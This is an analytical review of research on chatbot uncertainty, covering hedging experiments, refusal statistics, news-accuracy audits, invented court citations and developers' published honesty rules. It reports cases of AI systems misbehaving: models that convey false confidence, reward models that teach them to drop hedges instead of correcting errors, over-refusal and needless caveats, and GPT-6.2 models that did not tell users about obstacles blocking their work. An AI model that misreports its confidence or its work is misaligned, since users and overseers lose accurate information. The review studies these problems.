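| Plain answer from a system that sometimes used such hedges | 92.2% | 43.6% |
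| Plain answer from a system that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |

When a system never hedged, its right answers raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points and its wrong answers lowered it by 31.7, about three times as much. At those rates, giving an answer helps on average only if it is more than 75% likely to be right, which is close to the 79% threshold from the sorting task. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two tasks have little in common, but in both, people followed bad advice so readily that an answer with an even chance of being right would do more harm than good on average.

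The same table gives a rough idea of when to hedge. Adding a first-person hedge lost 3 points when the answer was right and gained 8.4 when it was wrong, so it would have helped on answers with less than about a 74% chance of being right. A hedged answer beat no answer when that chance was above about 53%. On these figures, a system would do best to decline below 53%, hedge between 53% and 74%, and answer plainly above 74%. The exact thresholds are unreliable because they rest on eight questions and an exploratory analysis, and impersonal hedges would give different ones. But the order of the three options makes sense, and so does the conclusion that hedging an answer that is 95% likely to be right would mostly do harm, as blanket warnings do.

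The comparison uses people who worked without AI to stand in for people whose chatbot declined to answer, which may overstate the benefit of abstention. People without AI searched the internet for 92.9% of questions, compared with 19.1% for people with the unhedged assistant. Someone who expected an answer and got "I don't know" might search as often as people without AI, or might give up.

Most participants understood the hedges as the researchers had hoped. Of the 186 who saw them, 102 thought the assistant had been unable to answer that particular question. A few suspected that it was protecting itself from blame or trying to seem human. More people may suspect these motives if a product hedges constantly, and the hedges would then stop working.

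### Confident wording and first impressions

The medical experiment gave participants no feedback, so they couldn't learn how far to trust the assistant's wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how people learn this, using a trivia game about national capitals. (This is not the team behind the *Nature* paper on larger models.) Players could rely on an AI agent called Marvin or look up the answer later.

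In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening words of Marvin's answers. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that began with something like "I'm certain it's" and about 10% of those that began with a hedge. They also relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, apparently because they took the absence of doubt as confidence.

In the second version, people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. A new group of 25 played each of three variants. In one, Marvin's confident answers were always right and its hedged answers always wrong. In the other two, Marvin's wording was misleading on five of the first 20 questions and reliable after that.

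| Marvin's wording | Good choices in the misleading rounds | Good choices in the reliable rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always reliable | – | 97% |
| Five wrong answers stated confidently | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers hedged | 66% | 98% |

People recovered fully from needless hedging but not from confident errors. They also began to rely slightly more on hedged answers, 9% of the time compared with 3% in the first version, although every hedged answer in their game was wrong. A few confident errors seem to have made them worse at interpreting Marvin's other signals too. The scoring may have contributed to the difference in recovery, because players lost a point for trusting a confident error but lost nothing for an unnecessary look-up.

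Players relied on confidently worded wrong answers 73% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems. In the first 20 rounds, 66% of Marvin's confident answers were right, so relying on all of them would have earned an average of about a third of a point per answer. Trusting Marvin was sensible because players didn't know the capitals and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The problem was that Marvin worded right and wrong answers the same way. The 73% figure is also based on at most 125 decisions, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones.

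Zhou and colleagues then asked whether human feedback might discourage hedging. In public collections of paired replies that developers use to train reward models, they found hedges in 5.02% of the replies people rejected and 4.47% of the ones they chose. A reward model trained on these collections penalized hedging far more strongly. For short answers about capital cities, it gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to answers with confident phrases and −1.86 to answers with hedges. Base models used more hedges than confident phrases, while models trained with human feedback did the reverse.

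The researchers conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty. The small difference in the collections could arise without bias, because hedged answers were wrong more often than others in the tests for *Wrong with Confidence*, and a fair rater would therefore reject them more often too. But the reward model penalized the phrase whatever the answer, and a model trained with that reward model would learn to drop the hedge rather than correct the mistake.

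### Judging accuracy from the reply

Users who can't check an answer judge it by other features of the reply, some of which have little to do with accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared a model's internal confidence in its answers with people's estimates of the probability that those answers were right. Participants made their estimates after reading the question and the model's explanation. The estimates varied with the explanation's length and uncertainty wording, both of which a developer can change without changing the answer. The wording could help users if it reflected a good confidence score, such as those Kapoor and colleagues trained, but length is a poor guide to accuracy because a long answer has more room for errors.

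*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the reply included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, though fluent models produce fewer such contradictions.

Kim and colleagues recorded participants' clicks and asked what they had based their answers on. Participants reported reading the linked sources for 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%. One said it was enough for a link's title to agree with the AI. Not opening links is risky when a system cites a real page for a claim the page doesn't contain, as HalluHard found the leading models often did.

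People can also become more accurate and more overconfident at the same time. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) had 1,364 people answer ten questions and showed some of them a model's answer and its stated confidence. In that group, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9% and average confidence rose from 68.5% to 84.5%, so the gap between them widened from about 6 points to about 15. Someone that confident has less reason to check the next answer, even though nearly a third of their answers are still wrong.

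Subtle errors are probably the hardest to judge. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), an earlier experiment by some of the researchers who ran the study of abstentions, participants were most sure of their accuracy ratings for genuine answers, less sure for major hallucinations and least sure for minor ones. Some may have realized that they couldn't tell whether an answer was accurate. People with such doubts might well check an answer, but the study didn't measure what participants would do next.

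### Real stakes and months of use

Almost none of the participants in these experiments needed the answer. In the studies of abstentions, medical questions and sorted phrases, they earned the same money whether they were right or wrong, and the penalty in the capitals game was one point. Kim and colleagues note that people may behave differently when the symptoms are their own. People with something to lose might value an honest "I don't know" more than Nahar's participants did, but they might also find it more frustrating, so the lack of stakes could have biased satisfaction in either direction.

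The two main studies of abstention and hedging used assistants that were wrong in half of their answers, far more often than a current chatbot is on everyday questions, so they make caution look more useful than it would be in ordinary use. Based on the figures from the medical experiment, plain answers from a system that is right 98% of the time would make people nearly 10 points more accurate than searching alone. Such a system should decline only the few questions on which its confidence is low. The experiments are therefore more useful for deciding how to handle a doubtful answer than for estimating how often doubtful answers occur.

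Participants spent about 17 minutes on the study of abstentions and 20 on the medical questions, which is too short to show most of what happens to trust over time. They learned of their mistakes only in the capitals game, where they were told immediately every time. In ordinary use, someone may discover an invented reference weeks later or never, and may forget which system supplied it.

A better study would follow people for several months as they asked their own questions. It would randomly assign each person a version of the same model, with the versions differing only in the confidence level below which they decline to answer, say 50%, 75% or 90%. Deliberately giving people false medical answers would be unethical, so the thresholds would have to stay within a range the developer already considers acceptable. Work that someone checks anyway, such as computer code or legal documents,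 would be a good place to start because checking would reveal mistakes and the mistakes would have consequences.

The researchers would need to record what people finally believed or did, as well as what the model told them. After an abstention, a user might search elsewhere, turn to a less careful chatbot, give up, or rephrase the question until the model guesses. Declining has a different downside in each case, and no experiment described here measured these downsides. The researchers would also need to keep people in the study after they stopped using the system, since otherwise the results for the strictest version would come only from people patient enough to keep using it.

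Such a study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong answers from 2% to 1%, researchers would need to check about 2,300 answers in each group, and more in practice because one person's questions tend to resemble each other. To detect a fall in a dangerous error from once in 5,000 answers to once in 10,000, they would need about 235,000 in each group. Only a company with a popular product could easily collect that many, and it would need outside researchers to check them.

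If early confident errors have lasting effects, as the capitals game suggests, long-time chatbot users will bring habits they formed with systems that rarely declined to answer. They may dislike a cautious version at first simply because it is unfamiliar. The study would need some newcomers for comparison, and it would have to run long enough for experienced users to change their habits.

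## What is seen in products in use and in developers' published rules

Researchers usually choose the questions in experiments, but visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena write their own. Each visitor reads replies from two language models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons, each based on a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a small language model to classify the rest. The model was 88% accurate in a test.

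The labels separate "technical" refusals, where a model lacks the information or ability to answer, from "ethical" ones, where it declines for safety reasons. They also separate refusals from disclaimers, where the model mentions a limitation but still attempts the task. A disclaimer is close to a hedge. For example, a model might say that it can't be certain of Real Madrid's next lineup and then suggest a likely one.

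| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Voters disliked both kinds of refusal, but a technical refusal won twice as often as an ethical one. After controlling for the competing models and the length of their replies, Pasch found that a technical disclaimer lowered the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, a technical refusal by 21 and an ethical refusal by 37. This order is consistent with the laboratory finding that people prefer a hedged or even a false answer to none.

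Not every technical refusal is an admission of ignorance. In Pasch's example, a model can't give the current gold price because it has no live data. A web search would solve that problem without making the model any better at signalling when its answers are unreliable. The votes also show only which reply people preferred, since nobody marked the replies right or wrong. If the rival model had no live data either, the gold price it gave was probably out of date or invented, but a voter who didn't check could still have preferred it. The 13% of cases in which a technical refusal beat an ordinary reply may or may not be ones where the voter noticed a mistake.

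Technical refusals did slightly better when they stayed close to the subject of the request, but making them longer had no significant effect. When a model can't look up a price, a reply that specifically mentions this will probably annoy people less than a general apology.

### Chatbots that stopped declining news questions

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tests leading chatbots every month on false claims circulating in the news. It sorts replies into those that repeat the claim, those that refute it and those that do neither, which it calls non-responses. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), non-responses fell from 31% in August 2024 to none in August 2025, while replies that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

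Including June and July 2025 changes the comparison. NewsGuard (2025) counted 94 false replies, 38 non-responses and 198 refutations among 330 replies in June, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives the July figures. In the table, the refutation rates for the two Augusts are calculated by subtracting the other categories from 100%, and the last row is calculated from the rows above.

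| | August 2024 | June 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 28% | 20% | 35% |
| Non-response | 31% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| False replies, out of those that took a position | 26% | 32% | 21% | 35% |

Per hundred prompts, chatbots gave 31 fewer non-responses, 17 more false replies and 14 more refutations in the second August than in the first. By the decision rule, this change was worthwhile only if repeating a falsehood does less than about 82% as much harm as refuting one does good. But if NewsGuard had stopped a month earlier, it would have found 26 fewer non-responses, two more false replies and 24 more refutations, which almost anyone would call an improvement.

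The fall in non-responses is therefore much better established than the rise in falsehoods. Non-responses fell in every later round shown here, but false replies jumped by 15 points between July and August 2025. The false claims tested change with the news, and some months' claims may be harder to refute. The June total is 30 replies per chatbot, too few to rank products with much confidence. Dataconomy (2025) reports August rates of 10% for Claude and 17% for Google's Gemini, which would be three and five false replies if each chatbot again gave 30.

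NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that had declined to answer because their training data ended too early began to search the web, and some of what they found was false, including material that Russian disinformation networks had planted. This explanation is sensible, but the companies also replaced their models during the year, and the audit can't separate the effects of the two changes. Adopting search also doesn't explain the result for Perplexity, which was built around web search from the start. Dataconomy reports that its rate of false replies rose from zero in 2024 to 46%.

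In July NewsGuard defined its "fail rate" as false replies plus non-responses. By that definition, the rate fell from 49% to 35% between August 2024 and August 2025, although NewsGuard's press release, *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report Finds that AI Models Spread Falsehoods* (2025), announced that the average fail rate had doubled. NewsGuard's *Monthly AI False Claims Monitor* describes non-responses as a way of avoiding the problem, and advertises testing services to AI companies on the same page. Counting a non-response as a failure is reasonable when a reliable refutation is available, but a developer who followed the combined rate would have no reason to prefer a non-response to a falsehood.

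### The same questions every day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The staff scored replies on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, and timeliness covers whether it recognizes that its knowledge may be out of date.

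The results were mixed but less alarming than NewsGuard's. Models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. Their mistakes were often about date or scope. Some models presented an old policy or figure as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. In a few cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

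Most of these faults call for something other than "I don't know". A person who asks about a rule that differs between England and Scotland needs to be given both versions or asked where they live. A chatbot that gives only the English rule, without saying so, makes a confident error for a reader in Scotland, even if the rule is correct for England. Repeating the questions daily is valuable because someone who asks only on the Sunday can't tell that Monday's answer would have been different.

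Full Fact and NewsGuard both chose questions that suited their purpose, so neither result shows how often chatbots mislead people in general. NewsGuard starts from claims it already knows to be false, which makes errors more likely. Full Fact's set of questions is broader but small, and it covers topics of particular interest to the British public.

### The commercial case for answering

If users dislike abstentions, a company that makes its chatbot more cautious may lose customers to one that doesn't. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar argument at a conference in September 2023. He said developers could make a model say only what it was completely sure of, but that such a crude limit would remove the magic people liked. A month earlier, the president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools for marketing, had gone further by calling hallucinations "an added bonus", as O'Brien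 (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will …*.

Both men were partly talking about invention, which people want from a system that writes slogans or stories. A request for ten product names has no true answer, so fulfilling it doesn't require certainty. The argument is harder to defend for a question about a date or a drug dose, where the user hasn't asked for anything invented.

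Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, applied the argument to factual questions in a 2025 essay, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, which Live Science republished. He was responding to a proposal by Kalai and colleagues that models should answer only when their confidence is above a stated level. Xing accepted that this would reduce hallucinations, but predicted that users would quickly leave if even 30% of their questions were answered with "I don't know".

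The experiments on users strengthen this argument. People notice at once when a system declines to answer, but they may discover a false answer weeks later or never. When they compare a cautious system with one that guesses, they therefore overlook most of the guessing system's errors. Even if every user would be better off with the cautious system, the first company to offer it could lose business, and its competitors would have little reason to follow.

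Xing's second point is that comparing several possible answers before deciding whether to answer takes more computing power than writing the first one and stopping. Xing concedes that cheaper energy and better chips may make such checks affordable, but points out that guessing will always be cheaper.

How much extra computing caution takes depends on the method. Kalai and colleagues had models answer every question twice, which roughly doubles the computing, and GopherCite generated many candidate answers before picking one. Kadavath and colleagues, however, estimated confidence with one extra output before the model had written anything. TruthRL moved the extra computing into training. The trained model then declined as part of its normal reply, and "I don't know" takes less computing than an invented paragraph. The objection therefore applies to some kinds of caution but hardly to others.

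The 30% figure is also a doubtful description of everyday use. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test OpenAI built to be hard, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Someone who mostly asks for recipes, email drafts and well-known facts would see the model decline far less often. The commercial risk depends on how often people ask questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, and only the companies have good records of that.

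### What people do after a refusal

Companies could test Altman's and Xing's claims by checking whether people who receive more abstentions return less often. The closest published evidence concerns refusals of risky requests. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined two large public collections of conversations with 15 models and wrote that nobody had yet measured on any production model whether refusals drive users away.

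A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse one person's request and fulfil a nearly identical one from another. Kireyev used this variation to compare what the two people did next. In one case, two people sent the open model Vicuna exactly the same request for a violent speech by a gangster. The person it refused left, and the person it answered sent another message. The study adjusted for the content of the request and for how risky a moderation program rated it.

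Some models appeared in more than one set of conversations, so Kireyev estimated the effect separately for each combination of model and set. In seven of the 13 combinations with precise enough estimates, a refusal made the user less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was 17.4 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and 9.8 points for the version released in January 2024.

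With an open model called Koala, people who met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than people who didn't. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. A company that looked only at its raw figures could badly overestimate how much its refusals discourage people from continuing.

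This is not a direct test of "I don't know", because the study left out every request that the moderation program rated harmless, which would include a question about when a library opened. The votes in Pasch's study suggest that people mind a safety refusal more than an admission that the model can't answer. If so, the figures for abstention would be smaller. But the two studies measured different things, and a person who wanted a fact might have less reason to stay than one who hoped to persuade the model to comply.

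Sending another message also doesn't necessarily mean that a user is satisfied. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the original request. These users stayed because they had not got what they wanted, while someone who receives a correct date may leave satisfied after one reply. Kireyev measured only behavior within a conversation, so the results can't show whether refusals lose customers.

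Kireyev cites a study of a banking chatbot by Li and colleagues (2020), which looked at people who gave up on it for good. About 45% of them left after a single failure to make progress, and 90% after three or fewer. These percentages support Xing less strongly than they appear to, because they describe only the people who left. To calculate how much a failure raised the chance of leaving, we would also need to know how many people met the same failures and stayed.

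A company that holds the logs could in principle use Kireyev's method to measure how declining to answer affects users' later behaviour. A model near its confidence threshold will sometimes answer a factual question and sometimes decline it, so the company could compare what users do after each response. Kireyev suggests extending the method to other features of replies, including hedging.

### Invented cases in court

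The other side of the commercial argument is the harm errors cause, and courts have produced the most detailed public record of it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, lawyers who had used ChatGPT for research cited at least six court decisions that didn't exist. When their opponents and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

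Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It contained 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), and they are the least able to recognize a false citation.

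Charlotin's database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing. The count is a minimum, and it depends on how carefully courts and opponents check.

The number of court decisions involving AI-faked cases grew very fast at first. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025, with about 90% from that year. The quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376. The last quarter had 117 so far when Robert's article appeared in November. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

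Part of the latest fall may disappear, since Charlotin continues to add cases to the database as people find them. If the decline is real, search is at least as likely a cause as abstention, because a system that can look up a case has less need to invent one or to say that it doesn't know. Mistakes may also be changing form. HalluHard found that search removed most invented references but left many claims that the cited source didn't support, which a judge can catch only by reading the decision itself. Hicks's list of errors that lawyers now need to look for includes arguments that subtly damage their own client's case.

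Charlotin doesn't consider the total very large. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by the legal software company Clio, compares about 955 documented American cases with roughly 40 million filed since the start of 2023, or one in 41,000. This gives a sense of scale but is not an error rate, because the documented cases leave out any that escaped notice and the 40 million include millions in which nobody used a chatbot.

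The court cases matter to the commercial argument mainly because they show harm to people who didn't choose the product. When a chatbot invents a precedent, the opposing lawyer spends hours searching for it and the judge has to write about it. Judges told Bloomberg Government that the problem distracts them from the merits of their cases. A company deciding how often its system should decline to answer will see the subscriptions it loses, but not the time that lawyers and judges lose. Even perfect data on customer departures would therefore leave out part of the harm, and the level of caution that maximized revenue could be too low for everyone else.

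### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI publishes the rules it intends its models to follow in its *Model Spec* (2025), which it revises from time to time. It ranks the five outcomes from the library example from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

This ranking differs from ordinary right-or-wrong grading. It also places abstentions above false answers, the opposite of what Nahar's participants preferred, so a developer who trains a model on ratings like theirs will make it less likely to follow the published rule.

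But a ranking doesn't set a threshold, because it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than the next. By the decision rule, the threshold for a plain answer is 9% if the penalty for a confident wrong answer is a tenth of the reward for a right one, and 90% if the penalty is nine times the reward. Both thresholds are consistent with OpenAI's ranking, so a system could follow it and be either reckless or very cautious.

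Because a hedged right answer ranks below a confident one, a model that hedges every answer does worse than it could on every question it gets right. The best policy under this ranking is to hedge only when there is real doubt, as the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues also suggested.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic focuses on Claude's confidence rather than on outcomes. Anthropic wants Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should say when it is unsure or doesn't know, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also counts needless caveats as a fault.

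Such a rule needs no table of penalties, but it assumes that a model has a level of confidence it can report. Kumaran's work casts some doubt on that, since stated confidence predicted whether a model would keep its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A model could accurately report how ready it is to commit to an answer and still mislead the reader. The constitution also gives less guidance than OpenAI's ranking on when a doubtful answer is worse than none, because a guess that Claude labels as a guess satisfies the rule however unlikely it is to be correct.

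### Where practice departs from the rules

OpenAI has measured how well its models follow the Model Spec. For *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used models such as GPT-5 to help write 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the document. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

These figures are weak evidence of how models handle uncertainty. There are fewer than three conversations per point, so a model could break the rule on confident errors every time and lose little from its total score. One published example tests whether a model told to write a single haiku will resist a request for three. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score, and it may give higher scores to replies that resemble its own. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the scores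 don't weight conversations by importance or by how often such situations arise.

On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, o4-mini almost never declined to answer, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that treats a wrong answer as worse than no answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini came much closer to following that rule. When the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, they neither hedged nor told the user about the problem.

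The comparison is less direct for Anthropic because its rule concerns whether wrong answers come with an expression of doubt, and the published rates don't measure that. Claude Fable 5.1 guessed slightly more readily than Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience, which looks like a move away from acknowledging ignorance, but some of those guesses may have expressed doubt. To check whether the model follows the rule, a tester would have to record how confident each reply sounds to a reader and compare that with how often such replies are right.
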